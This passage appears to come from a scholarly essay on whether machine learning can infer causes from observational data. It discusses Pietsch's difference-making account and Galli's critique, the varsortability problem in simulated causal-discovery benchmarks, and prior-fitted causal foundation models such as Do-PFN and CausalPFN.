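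They demonstrate the problem on images of three handwritten digits in coloured ink, where the colour of the ink always matches the size of the digit. Neural networks trained on 60,000 images made no errors on new images of the same kind. When the researchers edited one digit so that shape and colour no longer matched, the networks gave the wrong answer, judged by shape, in 26 per cent of cases. The earlier accuracy figures did not reveal this because colour and shape always matched in the data.

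Khanzadeh and colleagues also propose a remedy. Their procedure lists the candidate models that fit, finds an intervention on which they disagree, carries it out and discards the candidates that predicted wrongly. It repeats this until no intervention within a chosen limit would separate the remaining candidates, which took an average of 13.6 edits per image on the digit images. The resulting guarantee covers interventions that nobody has tried, but only if the original list included the true model. When a network bypassed a component that every candidate relied on, the guarantee could be false without any warning, and twenty extra random tests exposed the error in only 69 per cent of cases.

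All of these proofs treat causal models as either possible or impossible, without weighing how plausible each one is. Bynum, Ranganath and Cho (2026), in *Computational Identifiability*, instead start from a probability distribution over causal models and search for an estimator that usually comes close to the right answer on models drawn from it. If the search succeeds, they count the effect as identifiable, given that distribution and a stated tolerance for error. This is useful when the sample is small or the graph uncertain, but the conclusion can come mostly from the distribution rather than the data. If 99 per cent of the models that produce the 800-person table were age models, "−10" would meet a 1 per cent error tolerance for that table. Someone whose distribution made 99 per cent of them blood-pressure models would get +15 from the same table.

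### Agents that adapt to change

In 2024 Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt published a theorem that people sometimes cite as evidence that learning systems can acquire causal knowledge without being given it in advance. They consider an agent that chooses actions to earn a reward in an environment whose mechanisms may change. They proved that if the agent adapts well to a sufficiently wide range of changes, it must have learned a causal model of the variables that influence its reward.

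The argument works by reconstructing the causal model from the agent's choices. Suppose an agent knows that nobody will take the drug from now on and has to bet on whether patients will recover. Under the age story, 55 per cent will recover, so it should bet on recovery. Under the blood-pressure story, 42.5 per cent will, so it should bet against. An agent that bets correctly whichever story is true must therefore have information that the 800-person table lacks.

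An observer can work out the exact rates from a sequence of such bets. Suppose a fraction q of patients come from a ward where nobody takes the drug, and the rest from a ward where something prevents every recovery. Under the age story, the chance that a random patient recovers is 0.55q, which passes one half when q is about 0.91. If the agent changes its bet at that point, the observer can calculate that the recovery rate without the drug is 0.5/0.91, or 55 per cent. By repeating this for other variables and other changes, she can work out the whole graph and its probabilities. Richens and Everitt also show that an agent that adapts nearly optimally must have a nearly correct model, and that a correct model is enough to adapt well.

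The theorem requires that the agent know what change has occurred, that its best action depend on that change, and that its action not alter the variables it is betting on. It holds for all environments except a set of measure zero. The changes are interventions, including mixtures of interventions on any of the relevant variables, not just new samples from the old environment.

The theorem is therefore consistent with the causal hierarchy theorem, because it concerns what an agent must know if it succeeds under interventions, not how the agent learned it. An agent trained only on records like the 800-person table could not learn to place the right bets in both worlds, however long it trained. It would also need experience of interventions, causal information from someone else, or starting assumptions that happened to be true of its environment. Bengio's child experiences interventions by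 pushing things and seeing what happens, but a network trained on passive records would need one of the other two.

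## The case for causal knowledge by induction alone

The philosopher Wolfgang Pietsch thinks that the most successful machine-learning algorithms already infer causes from passive records, without needing anyone to specify beforehand which variable causes which. In *Big Data* (2021), he attributes their success to a kind of reasoning that John Stuart Mill described in the nineteenth century.

### Comparing cases that differ in one respect

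Pietsch's *A difference-making account of causation* (2016) defines a cause relative to a *background*, the other circumstances in which two things occur. Suppose a circumstance A and a phenomenon C both occur in background B. A is *causally relevant* to C with respect to B if C would not have occurred without A, and *causally irrelevant* if C would still have occurred. Nobody can observe what would have occurred, so Pietsch looks for an actual case without A that otherwise differs from this one only in ways that make no difference to C.

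This gives him two rules for comparing a pair of cases. Under the *method of difference*, if A and C are both present in one case and both absent in the other, A is relevant to C. Under the *strict method of agreement*, if A is present in only one case but C is present in both, A is irrelevant to C. Both rules require a *homogeneous* background, which means roughly that nothing else that could affect C differs between the cases.

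Pietsch (2026), in *Words as Difference Makers*, gives the example of finding out which switch controls which ceiling light in an unfamiliar living room. A visitor flips one switch at a time and leaves the others alone. If a light comes on, that switch controls it. She doesn't need to check whether the oven is on, because she knows that ovens have nothing to do with ceiling lights.

Pietsch calls this *variational induction*. He contrasts it with *enumerative induction*, in which each new instance of a rule makes us more confident of it. The visitor would learn almost nothing about the wiring from a thousand evenings with every switch on and every light lit, but she could learn most of it from a few evenings with different switches on.

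An algorithm can make the same comparisons. In *Aspects of theory-ladenness in data-intensive science*, Pietsch gives the example of classification trees, which sort cases by one variable at a time. Suppose we have a record of eight nights, one for each combination of settings of a wall switch, a lamp switch and an oven switch. The lamp lights only on the two nights when the wall switch and the lamp switch are both on.

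The algorithm picks the column that most reduces uncertainty about the lamp, initially 0.81 bits. Knowing the position of the wall switch removes 0.31 bits, as does knowing the position of the lamp's own switch, but knowing about the oven removes none. The algorithm might therefore split the nights by the wall switch, then split the four nights with the wall switch on by the lamp's own switch, which separates the nights when the lamp was lit from those when it was not. The resulting rule is that the lamp lights if and only if both switches are on.

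### External and internal assumptions

Pietsch considers the idea of an entirely theory-free science absurd. But he thinks that the theory an algorithm requires is mostly *external*, which means that it concerns how researchers frame the problem. To trust the tree, an analyst must assume that

- she has included every variable that might be relevant;
- the rest of the background stays the same from case to case;
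- her variables divide up the world in a way that suits the question;
- she has enough cases to cover every relevant combination.

The analyst must also assume *determinism*, meaning that the circumstances completely fix the outcome. *Internal* assumptions concern how the variables affect one another, and Pietsch thinks she needs few or none of these. He compares her to an experimenter in a new field who varies one thing after another to see what happens. The experimenter uses theory to build her apparatus, but she isn't testing a theory.

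The external assumptions therefore include the choice of variables, some design knowledge and some general assumptions. Pietsch wants to do without the main thing Pearl asks for, subject-matter knowledge about the arrows in a causal diagram.

Many philosophers have objected that machine learning is never free of theory. *The Devil in the Data* (Andrews 2023) argues that scientists can't use it without theory, so there is no reason to think it differs fundamentally from older kinds of modelling. Andrews coined the term "theory-free ideal" for the opposing view, which Andrews considers both mistaken and harmful in practice. An earlier abstract of the paper traces this ideal to the belief that data perfectly reproduce the structure of the world. According to the abstract, most philosophers of science also accept that observation and measurement depend on theory, which can't be reconciled with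 that belief. Jens Ulrik Hansen and Paula Quinon argued in 2023 that expert knowledge is important in machine learning, and Pietsch recommends their article.

These are good arguments against Anderson's claim that theory is obsolete, but they don't refute Pietsch. An expert who chooses the columns and notices faulty records is contributing external theory, which Pietsch accepts. To refute him, we would have to show that the analyst must also know some of the causal arrows.

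### Whether more data helps

Pietsch admits that the external assumptions are rarely fully known, but he thinks that more data generally makes up for some of this. Extra variables make it more likely that the real cause is among them. They also produce more coincidences, which extra cases help to eliminate. Canali and Ratti, in *Between quantity and quality*, consider this the most systematic argument that more data is generally better for causal inference. They find similar thinking in cancer research, where scientists who lack drugs for some of the genes involved in tumours ask for more kinds of data, such as protein as well as DNA measurements.

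But they also describe what statisticians call the big data paradox. Like Titiunik, they point out that extra cases don't remove systematic error, so a confidence interval can narrow around a wrong answer. If a flaw shifted the estimate for the 800 people by 2 points, a 95 per cent interval would still contain the truth about nine times in ten, but with 80,000 people it would almost never contain it.

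Canali and Ratti also describe practical problems, some of which threaten Pietsch's external assumptions. Digital health data often over-represent some social groups, so even a very large dataset can lack important combinations of circumstances. Mass screening can put harmless and dangerous conditions under the same label, which makes the variable unsuitable for the question. Researchers who collect more data have less time and money to check its quality.

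### Galli's tables

In *Causal Inference from Big Data?*, Galli (2023) accepts Pietsch's external assumptions for the sake of argument. She supposes that the analyst has observed every combination of values the true causal structure can produce, without measurement errors or coincidences. She shows that other causal structures could still have produced the same observations.

One of her tables fits an old puzzle, which Pietsch also uses in his reply. A desert traveller has two enemies, one who drills a hole in his water bottle and one who poisons the water.

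| Observation | Hole in the bottle | Poison in the water | Drinks poisoned water | Dies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | no | yes |
| 2 | yes | no | no | yes |
| 3 | no | yes | yes | yes |
| 4 | no | no | no | no |

In observation 1 the traveller dies of thirst because the water runs out before he can drink it, so the hole *pre-empts* the poison. If we ignore the drinking column for now and compare observations 1 and 3, he dies with or without the hole, so the strict method of agreement implies that the hole is irrelevant when there is poison. Comparing observations 1 and 2 shows in the same way that the poison is irrelevant when there is a hole. The method treats the two enemies alike, even though only one of them killed him. It would give the same results for *overdetermination*, in which both causes operate and either would have been enough.

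Galli points out that another overdetermination story fits all four rows, even with the drinking column. The column shows that the traveller drank no poison in observation 1, but this rules out poisoning only if the poison has to be drunk to kill. If its fumes were deadly, for example, both enemies would have killed him in observation 1, and the table would look the same.

Another of Galli's tables is about an *epiphenomenon*, a side effect that accompanies a phenomenon without causing it. Pietsch's example is a woman called Anna who wears a raincoat when it rains.

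| Observation | Rain | Anna wears her raincoat | Street is wet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | yes | yes | yes |
| 6 | no | no | no |

To find out whether the raincoat affects the street, we would need two days with the same weather, one with the raincoat and one without, but the record has no such days. Pietsch's rules therefore can't show that the raincoat is irrelevant. They can show that rain is relevant, but only if we let the raincoat vary with the rain, which we do because the raincoat is an effect of the rain. Galli objects that this is an assumption about how the variables affect one another, a kind of assumption Pietsch said he didn't need.

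Her remaining objection is that the same two rows don't settle the direction of causation, since they would also fit a world in which raincoats or wet streets bring rain. The difficulty resembles the Markov equivalence of chains and forks. Pietsch has suggested recording when each event occurs, but Galli notes that this doesn't help with surveys that measure everything at the same time.

The classification tree has this problem too. Suppose the record of eight nights also includes a light sensor on the opposite wall, which registers light exactly when the lamp is on. The sensor column alone removes all 0.81 bits of uncertainty, so the algorithm would split on that column and stop, and neither switch would appear in its rule. The new rule predicts the lamp perfectly, but covering the sensor would not turn the lamp off.

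### Pietsch's reply

Pietsch agrees that different causal models can fit the same observations. In his 2026 reply, *Big Data and Causation*, he argues that this is harmless if we accept some controversial premises. One is that every causal statement is relative to a background, so a causal conclusion may change when the background does. Another is *instrumentalism* about causation, the view that we should judge causal models by what they imply about which circumstances make a difference. If two models have the same implications about this, Pietsch thinks they also have the same implications about what we can predict and manipulate. He also assumes *strict determinism*, under which a single exception refutes a claim that a circumstance is relevant or irrelevant.

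This seems a good answer to the puzzle of the traveller. The table covers every combination of hole and poison, so anyone who wants to save him knows to stop both enemies, whichever causal story is true. A court would still want to know who killed him, but that question concerns a single case, and Pietsch could reasonably leave it aside. He adds that investigators can often tell the stories apart by finding another variable to change, such as an antidote in the water.

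His answer about the raincoat is much less convincing. Pietsch says that, in a background where Anna is always outdoors, manipulating the side effect, here the raincoat, necessarily changes the other variable too. He acknowledges that this may sound odd, but it is true in the sense that, on the days in the record, the raincoat changes only when the weather does. Now suppose someone considers hiding Anna's raincoat on a rainy day to dry the street. Pietsch would say that this changes the background, so the earlier conclusion no longer applies. That person then can't use the observations to predict what hiding the raincoat will do.

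The problem applies to interventions in general. Intervening changes how a variable gets its value, and this almost always changes the background. The doctor who gives the drug to all 800 puts them in a situation that the table doesn't describe. Models that agree about every observed circumstance can disagree about this new one, as the age and blood-pressure stories do. So Pietsch answers Galli only by giving up most of the guidance for action that made causal knowledge worth having. He partly concedes this when he says that whether we can use a side effect to manipulate something depends on the background, and that some variables are much more useful for manipulation than others.

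His argument about more varied data is better. An observer from another planet might at first think that Anna's raincoat wets the street. If the observer then sees that the street is also wet on rainy days when Anna stays indoors without her raincoat, the idea becomes much less plausible. Natural variation of this kind can partly substitute for an experiment.

But even then the observations don't settle the matter by themselves. They also fit a theory in which rain wets the street while Anna is indoors and her raincoat wets it while she is outdoors:

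wet = raincoat or (rain and Anna indoors).

This is correct in all four combinations of weather and whereabouts. It also implies that taking away Anna's raincoat while she is outdoors would keep the street dry in the rain. We wouldn't believe that, because we know that whether Anna is at home doesn't affect the street, but the observer from another planet doesn't know this. The observer might prefer the simpler theory, but Galli argues that choosing the structure with the fewest causal connections already involves an assumption about them.

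To find the direction of causation, Pietsch proposes looking for events that interrupt or stimulate part of a system. If three toothed wheels turn together, we can find out which one is in the middle by moving neighbouring wheels apart. If three billiard balls strike one another in turn, we can push the third with a cue. The first two don't move, so the third can't be the cause of their motion.

These are good ways to discover causes, and they are interventions in Pearl's sense even when someone else carries them out and the observer only watches. They depend on the assumption that the cue pushes the third ball and doesn't also hold the first two still. We can see this with billiard balls, but with genes or interest rates it may be the main thing in dispute.

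### What a homogeneous background assumes

The example of the 800 people shows how much causal knowledge the homogeneity condition can contain. Under strict determinism, the table supports no conclusions. Only 210 of the 300 people with Z = 1 who took the drug recovered, so some relevant circumstance must be missing. Pietsch allows a statistical version of his method, which compares probabilities instead of single cases, and he regards randomised trials as an example. So suppose that, apart from Z, the people who took the drug and those who didn't are alike in everything relevant.

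We still have to decide whether Z may differ between the groups we compare. Under Pietsch's condition, as Galli quotes it, a circumstance may vary if it is irrelevant to the outcome, if it lies on a causal chain from the treatment to the outcome, or if it is an effect of something on that chain. If Z is age, it is relevant and doesn't lie on the chain, so we must hold it fixed, which gives −10. If Z is blood pressure, the drug works through it, so it may vary, which gives +15. Applying the condition therefore requires the causal knowledge that the method was supposed to supply.

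Holding everything fixed except the treatment avoids the problem for the light switches, but in the blood-pressure story it removes the drug's benefit from the comparison. For a valid comparison, Titiunik requires that the columns include every variable that matters and none that the treatment has affected. Pietsch's list of external assumptions includes only the first requirement.

We could also try to learn from earlier comparisons which circumstances are irrelevant, but those comparisons need a homogeneous background too. Pietsch writes that we usually have "robust intuitions" about which circumstances might matter. That is true of switches and ovens, because we have used them for years, but less true of a database with thousands of gene measurements, which is the kind of case where people want an algorithm.

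Other work in the same tradition also suggests that homogeneity isn't enough. Twardy and Korb, in *A Criterion of Probabilistic Causation*, argue that homogeneity provides a criterion for causes only together with a causal interpretation of Bayesian networks. *Determinism and the Method of Difference* shows that the standard method of difference can contradict the principles of deterministic causation even when the background is homogeneous, and proposes a modified version. Social scientists have used methods that search for patterns such as "A is sufficient for B" in hundreds of studies. Baumgartner and Falk, in *Boolean Difference-Making*, say that these methods need a theory of causation to connect such patterns with causes.

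### What predictive success shows

Pietsch also has an argument that doesn't depend on the details of his method. Correlations that arise by pure chance are useless for forecasting. Among enough random sequences of zeros and ones, some will match the binary digits of π for as long as we like, but whether the next digit matches will still be a matter of chance. So if an algorithm predicts reliably, the correlation it relies on can't be pure chance. Pietsch can't imagine a justification for relying on it that doesn't involve causes, whether one variable affects the other or both share a cause.

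This seems right to me, but it establishes only that there is some causal connection, not which one. Pietsch calls a shared cause an *indirect* causal connection and counts knowledge of it as causal knowledge. Galli objects that by this standard an ordinary analysis of correlations also yields causal knowledge, and that such knowledge wouldn't tell us what to change.

Her example is a study of breast cancer in which researchers used machine learning and molecular measurements at diagnosis to predict how tumours would respond to chemotherapy. The predictions were also accurate in a separate dataset. Doctors could use them to spare some patients a treatment that wouldn't help and direct those patients to trials of new treatments. But suppose three signalling pathways were unusually active in the resistant tumours. Any of them might drive the tumour's growth, result from it or share a cause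 with it. Researchers would need experiments to find out which one a drug should target.

### Language models

Pietsch's most ambitious claim is about large language models, the systems behind chatbots. These models predict the next *token* (a word or part of a word) from the tokens before it. Pietsch treats the next token as the phenomenon and the earlier tokens as its circumstances.

Suppose the training text includes the sentence "the English word 'dog' translates to the German 'Hund'", along with variants that have "token" instead of "word", "French" instead of "German" or "cat" instead of "dog". Changing the language or the animal changes the final word, but changing "word" to "token" doesn't. Training adjusts the network to reduce its errors, and a network that missed one of these differences would make more errors. Networks can also represent combinations of circumstances. A unit that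 computes max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) gives 1 if both inputs are 1, and 0 if either is 0, so it could detect when "dog" and "German" are both present.

He also has evidence from how developers choose their data. The OpenAI researchers who trained GPT-2, an early language model, wanted text from as many domains and contexts as possible. Developers also usually delete repeated passages, which makes training faster and the models better. This improvement would be strange if the models learned by enumerative induction, since repetition would then be useful evidence.

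I think this plausibly explains how a network can learn grammar and vocabulary without being programmed with them, but it is less clear why the result should count as causal. By Pietsch's own account, his method doesn't distinguish causal connections from those that hold by definition, and "Hund" follows from "dog" and "German" because of what the words mean.

He also derives a result that limits what the training can teach. Suppose that a token follows a certain context in a share y of the training cases, and that the model gives it probability x. The average training error is then

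−y ln x − (1 − y) ln(1 − x),

which is smallest when x = y. So training pushes the model towards the frequencies in the text, which belong to the lowest rung of Pearl's ladder.

Pietsch replies to this kind of worry with another rain example. Rain fully determines whether the street is wet, while raincoats correctly indicate whether it is wet 95 per cent of the time. Any reliance on raincoats would add errors, so training should eliminate it. But that is because rain is the better predictor, not because it is the cause. If the record of rain were wrong one day in ten, raincoats would be a better predictor than the record, and training would favour them.

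Another problem is whether the causal structure a model finds in text represents relationships in the world. Pietsch writes that it does if developers choose the training texts adequately. The introduction to an earlier version of the article, *Nothing New Under the Sun*, does not include this sentence.

Much depends on what "adequately" means. A model trained on medical journals would learn to continue sentences about smoking with mentions of lung cancer. A model trained only on old cigarette advertisements might continue them with claims about smooth flavour and soothed throats, and it could predict other advertisements just as accurately. Anyone who prefers the journals is relying on a judgement about which authors understand causes. Many of the journals' claims also come from experiments, so a model that repeats them hasn't inferred causes from passive observation. The same is true of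 the chatbots that answer Pearl's question about banning cigarettes.

Richens and Everitt's theorem doesn't show that a model gains causal knowledge by learning to predict text. The theorem concerns agents that adapt to changes in their environment, and accurate prediction of ordinary text doesn't show that a model can adapt in this way. Language models may still answer causal questions well, which would be a reason to test their answers but not evidence that induction from observations was enough to give them causal knowledge.

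### Acting without causal inference

In *Can Robots Do Epidemiology?* (2022), the philosophers Alex Broadbent and Thomas Grote argue that it would be a mistake for epidemiologists to require a causal inference before basing an intervention on a prediction. They don't claim that algorithms discover causes.

Broadbent and Grote compare two studies of sudden kidney injury in hospital patients, both using records of US military veterans. In one, researchers tested which factors predicted a second injury. In the other, the AI company DeepMind built a system to predict injuries. Its researchers used medical theory where it improved accuracy, but they weren't trying to learn what causes kidney injury. The system would have prompted doctors to check on patients in 2.7 per cent of cases. They jokingly call this approach "robo-epidemiology".

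The obvious objection is that prediction doesn't establish causation. A barometer can predict a storm, but moving its needle won't change the weather. Broadbent and Grote consider four ways of turning this objection into a rule against robo-epidemiology.

One objection is that any association that holds up when we intervene is causal by definition. Defenders of induction alone answer that this tells us what to call a successful prediction, not how to find one. A second is that associations come from an underlying causal reality. They reply that philosophers disagree about what causation is, and science shouldn't have to wait for them to settle it. A third is that we have no right to trust a prediction without a causal inference. They answer that we rely on many things because of their track record, and that we needn't fully understand anaesthesia, for example, before making decisions about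 it. The last is that looking for causes is the only practical way to find good interventions. They say this may often be true, but it would justify a habit of looking for causes, not a ban on relying on predictions made without them.

Broadbent and Grote's positive argument is that causal graphs require researchers to define their variables first, and the variables may be wrong. For example, obesity might be several different conditions. It may also make people avoid exercise, which in turn makes them more obese, and a graph without loops can't easily represent this. Broadbent and Grote imagine a model that recommends a strange mixture of food-pricing rules, exercise prescriptions and television programmes for one region, which might work even though nobody can explain why it should.

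I agree that it might, and that researchers who considered only familiar variables would probably never think of it. But Broadbent and Grote acknowledge having no example of machine learning solving a classic problem in observational epidemiology. Their kidney example is also less radical than it looks, because the system predicts who will become ill, and the hope that observation will help comes from what doctors already know about treating kidneys. They also compare such a model to AlphaZero, a program that learned to play chess in unfamiliar ways. But AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, so it was trained on the results of its own moves.

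If nobody understands a mixture, people would need a track record of actual interventions. A region could try the programme, compare its residents' weight with that of similar regions, and learn that the programme worked without learning why. But it would have learned this from an experiment, not from the records that suggested the idea.

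## Tests on simulated data and models trained on it

Developers never check most causal methods against an experiment. They test them on simulated data, because whoever writes a simulator knows the causal graph and can calculate both potential outcomes for every simulated patient. They can also change one feature of the simulation at a time to see what makes the method fail. The three equations for the age story are a small simulator of this kind, and an estimator passes the test if it returns −10 points from their data.

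If the data are simulated from the blood-pressure story instead, the same estimator receives the same table and fails. A good score on simulated data therefore shows how a method performs when the simulator's assumptions hold, and someone still has to judge whether they hold in a hospital. Simulation is better at exposing bad methods. If a method fails on data designed to suit it, or needs a million cases to succeed on them, there is little reason to expect it to do well elsewhere.

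### Sorting by variance

Simulators can also contain unintended assumptions. The best-known case concerns causal discovery. In 2018 the NOTEARS algorithm turned the search for a causal graph into a single smooth optimisation problem. Among graphs without loops, it looks for one with few arrows that leaves little unexplained variance when each variable is predicted from its direct causes. Algorithms of this type did very well on simulated data. In *Beware of the Simulated DAG!* (2021), Alexander Reisach, Christof Seiler and Sebastian Weichwald traced much of that success to the way researchers simulate data.

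Simulated data usually come from a random graph in which each arrow has a random weight and each variable has added noise. Suppose A is pure noise with variance 1, B is 1.5 times A plus independent noise with variance 1, and C is 1.5 times B plus independent noise with variance 1. The variances of A, B and C are then 1, 3.25 and about 8.3. Variance tends to grow along the causal order because each variable inherits variation from its causes and adds its own, but a weak arrow from a high-variance cause can lead to an effect with lower variance.

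Reisach and his colleagues defined *varsortability* as the agreement between the causal order of the variables and their order by increasing variance, and found it high in commonly used simulation settings. They then built a deliberately simple algorithm that sorts the variables by increasing variance, regresses each one on those before it, and keeps the arrows that the regression supports. It performed as well as the more complex algorithms on the usual simulated data.

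With the correct arrow, A → B, the unexplained variance is 1 for A plus 1 for the noise in B, a total of 2. With the arrow reversed, it is 3.25 for B plus 0.31 for the part of A that B can't predict, a total of 3.56. The lower total belongs to the correct graph. If we rescale both variables to have variance 1, the totals are equal at 1.31, so the criterion can't distinguish the graphs. If we instead record B in units ten times as large, the correct graph leaves 1.01 and the reversed graph 0.34, so the lower total belongs to the wrong graph even though the causes haven't changed.

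When Reisach and his colleagues standardised their simulated data, the algorithms that had done well before failed to find the true graph or even its Markov equivalence class. The PC algorithm avoids this problem when it tests correlations, because correlations don't depend on units. In real datasets, units are chosen for convenience. Recording incomes in pence instead of pounds multiplies their variance by 10,000, which would push income towards the end of the inferred causal order.

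Variance carries causal information under the equal-noise condition in Peters and Bühlmann's result, and a simulator can meet that condition exactly. But an economist comparing income with years of schooling has no reason to think the noise terms have equal variance, and it is unclear what equality would mean for quantities in different units. Marcus Kaiser and Maksim Sipos made a similar criticism of NOTEARS in 2021, concluding that its dependence on scale made it unsuitable for finding causal relationships.

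Standardising the data doesn't remove every such clue. In 2023 Reisach and other colleagues showed that the share of a variable's variance that all the other variables together can explain also tends to rise along the causal order. This share doesn't depend on units, so a simple algorithm that sorts by it works equally well on rescaled data, and it too performed as well as established methods. In the A, B, C example the shares are 69, 91 and 88 per cent, so sorting by them would correctly put A first but swap the other two. Reisach and colleagues also found that every parameter of a simulation can affect this pattern, so a researcher who picks the parameters by habit also sets, without noticing, how easy the problem is.

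Average scores can also hide how unstable a method is. The philosopher Stefan Buijsman describes a neural discovery method by Diviyan Kalainathan and colleagues that found the true causal arrow in 54 of 100 runs and reversed it in 35. Someone who ran it once and got the reversed arrow would have had no sign that anything was wrong.

### Whether to trust simulated tests

Such results have made many people suspicious of simulated evidence in general. Poinsot, Panayiotou and colleagues (2025) defend it in *Causal Machine Learning Requires Rigorous Synthetic Experiments for Broader Adoption*, arguing that the problem is how researchers use simulations. Real datasets with known causal effects are rare, and none can show whether a method gets individual counterfactuals right. Only a simulation lets researchers vary the amount of confounding or noise while holding everything else fixed.

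They accept most of the complaints about current practice. Developers usually write the simulations that test their own methods, and they tend to simulate data that satisfy those methods' assumptions. Small choices in a simulation can also change which method performs best. When Alicia Curth and colleagues changed the outcome equations in a popular benchmark to make the treatment effect linear, but kept the patients' characteristics the same, the ranking of methods changed considerably.

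One attempted compromise is semi-synthetic data, which combine real people's characteristics with simulated outcomes. RealCause, a widely used tool, fits a generative model to a real dataset and then generates new data whose true effects are known. Poinsot and colleagues reran it on a benchmark about infant health. For the case RealCause's developers had reported, they confirmed an error of 0.17 in the average effect, whose true value was 4.02. When they changed only the random seed, the mean error over 20 seeds was 0.38 and the largest was 1.77. When they kept one seed and used 100 versions of the dataset, the mean error was 0.95 and the largest was 9.45. A causal method that ranked best under one seed could also rank among the worst under another.

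They also tested CausalNF, a neural method for estimating counterfactuals, outside the conditions its theory requires. Two mild violations did little harm. They then used two causal models that generate the same observations but different counterfactuals, so no method could tell them apart from the data. The network's estimates consistently matched the same model and had large errors whenever the other was true, so consistent estimates are not evidence that the data determined the answer.

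Poinsot and colleagues want researchers to publish a full description of the causal models, questions and data they simulate, including how they generate them and how often each kind of case comes up. They also want tests that deliberately break a method's assumptions. They acknowledge the opposing view that the field should concentrate on real experiments because a simulator can only include what its author thought of. They consider that work complementary to simulation, and suggest collecting more trials paired with observational data. Their defence of simulation works for diagnosis, because a simulation with a hidden confounder shows how badly a method does when there is one, but it can't show how often real data contain one.

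### Training on simulated causes

Researchers can also use simulated data to train a *causal foundation model*, a network that is trained on millions of simulated datasets with known effects and then estimates effects in a new dataset without further training. *Causal Foundation Models* (Stith, Rahmani and Cresswell, 2026) reviews the approach, which grew out of *prior-data fitted networks*. These networks learn to predict from simulated tables. The most successful of them, TabPFN, takes a whole table and a new row whose last entry is missing, and outputs a probability distribution for that entry.

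For causal questions, the training loop has four steps:

1. Draw a causal model at random from a *prior*, which is a probability distribution over causal models that the developers have written.
2. Run the model to produce an observational dataset, in which the treatment arises in the ordinary way.
3. Create some new individuals, set their treatment from outside, and use the remaining equations to calculate their outcomes.
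4. Feed the network the observational dataset, a new individual's characteristics and the chosen treatment, and adjust its weights to raise the probability it gives to the correct outcome.

The quantity that training minimises is the average of

−log q(y | do(t), x, D),

where q is the network's forecast, D the observational dataset, x the individual's characteristics and y the outcome in step 3. The network never receives interventional data as input. But its training depends on them completely, and real records can't provide them in the necessary numbers, since a record contains one outcome per person. A developer can train TabPFN's successors partly on real tables. For causal models, as Stith and colleagues explain, simulation is close to a necessity.

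Do-PFN (Robertson, Reuter and colleagues, 2025), one of the first two such models, shows how specific the prior has to be. Its training data are simulated from random graphs with up to ten variables. To compute each variable, the simulator takes a weighted sum of its direct causes, applies one of three functions (a square, an S-shaped curve, or a function that replaces negative numbers with zero), and adds noise. The datasets have between 10 and 2,200 rows. The network has 7.3 million parameters, far fewer than most language models have, and took 48 hours to train on one graphics card.

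Robertson and colleagues prove that this training leads to the best possible approximation of the outcomes under intervention, averaged over the simulated worlds. They add that this doesn't mean the network can estimate every causal effect. The table of 800 people shows the difference. Suppose a share a of the training worlds that produce this table follow the age story and the rest follow the blood-pressure story. The forecast that minimises the loss is a weighted average. With the drug, it is 45a + 57.5(1 − a) per cent, and without it, 55a + 42.5(1 − a). The difference is

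15 − 25a

percentage points. If the two stories are equally common in training, a perfectly trained network reports +2.5, which is wrong in both worlds. If 60 per cent of the worlds are age worlds, it reports no effect at all. The developers in effect chose the answer when they wrote the prior.

Whether a good network can report its uncertainty depends on what it predicts. A 51 per cent chance of recovery could reflect either chance differences in outcome among similar patients or doubt about which explanation is true. A network that predicted the *effect* could put half its probability near −10 and half near +15, showing a doctor that the data had not settled the question.

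### What each model assumes

The developers of the first three models took different views of how much the prior should rule out.

| Model | What it predicts | Worlds in the training prior | What the user must know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do-PFN | A person's outcome if treated or untreated | Many graphs, including some with hidden confounders | Values of the other variables before treatment |
| CausalPFN | The expected outcome under each treatment | Only worlds in which the measured variables account for all confounding | That the columns meet this condition |
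| CausalFM | The difference between a person's two potential outcomes | A separate prior, and a separate network, for each of three settings | Which setting applies |

CausalPFN, which Vahid Balazadeh and colleagues released at about the same time as Do-PFN, has 20 million parameters. Its prior contains only worlds in which unconfoundedness holds and every kind of person has some chance of each treatment. Given the 800-person table, it should return roughly −10 whatever Z is, because that would be right in every world it was trained on. If the user leaves out the Z column, it should return roughly +15. The estimate therefore depends on which columns the user includes, as it does with an ordinary regression. Balazadeh and colleagues proved that, as the dataset grows, the model's average forecast converges on the truth if and only if every pair of worlds in the prior that produce the same observations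 also have the same expected outcomes.

*Foundation Models for Causal Inference via Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (Ma, Frauen and colleagues, 2025) presents CausalFM, which covers more situations. One network assumes that the measured variables account for all confounding, a second assumes the front-door structure, as in the tar example, and a third assumes that the data include a valid instrument. If we gave the smoking, tar and cancer data to the front-door network, it should attribute about 8 points of the difference in cancer rates to smoking. The first network, given the same data without the tar column, should attribute all 20. Choosing between the networks requires knowledge of how smoking affects the lungs.

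Ma and colleagues also prove a result that they direct against Do-PFN. For a method to converge on the right answer whenever a particular set of identifying assumptions holds, its prior must, barring lucky cancellations, give zero probability to worlds that violate those assumptions but produce the same observations. In the 800-person case, converging on −10 requires that a be exactly 1. If 1 per cent of the matching worlds are blood-pressure worlds, the network's estimate stays at −9.75 however much data it receives.

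The theorem is less damaging to Do-PFN than it sounds. A quarter of a point is a small loss for allowing that the age story might be wrong, and a researcher who isn't sure which setting she is in can't rely on the theorem's guarantee for CausalFM either. Ma and colleagues make a better argument in their appendix. If the prior allows hidden confounding of any strength, forecasts that reflect this uncertainty are too vague to be useful. If it allows only weak hidden confounding, the developers have made a substantive assumption about the world, which could be false and which they should disclose to users. Robertson and colleagues accept that their model depends on its prior resembling reality, and they hope users will recognize from wide forecasts when an effect isn't identifiable.

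### How the models score

Robertson and colleagues tested Do-PFN on six causal structures, with 100 simulated datasets for each. It predicted the results of interventions better than ordinary predictive models, including a control network trained on the same simulated worlds to predict what would be observed without an intervention, so the interventional targets made a difference. It also did about as well as a method given the true causal graph. For the structure with an unmeasured confounder, its forecasts were suitably wide, and its stated ranges contained the true value about as often as they should. When the measured variables didn't account for all confounding, every method got worse, though Do-PFN remained the most accurate.

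These tests favour Do-PFN. The test worlds use the same three functions and the same range of weights as the training worlds, and both add noise to the effect, which often reveals the direction of a causal arrow. The network may well have learned to use that clue, as Robertson and colleagues suggest when they write of causal traces in the data. If so, it discovers some causal structure from observations, but only because its developers built the necessary assumption about noise into every training world. In its two tests with real data, on smartphone sales and law-school grades, the correct answers come from a model fitted to an agreed causal graph, not from an experiment.

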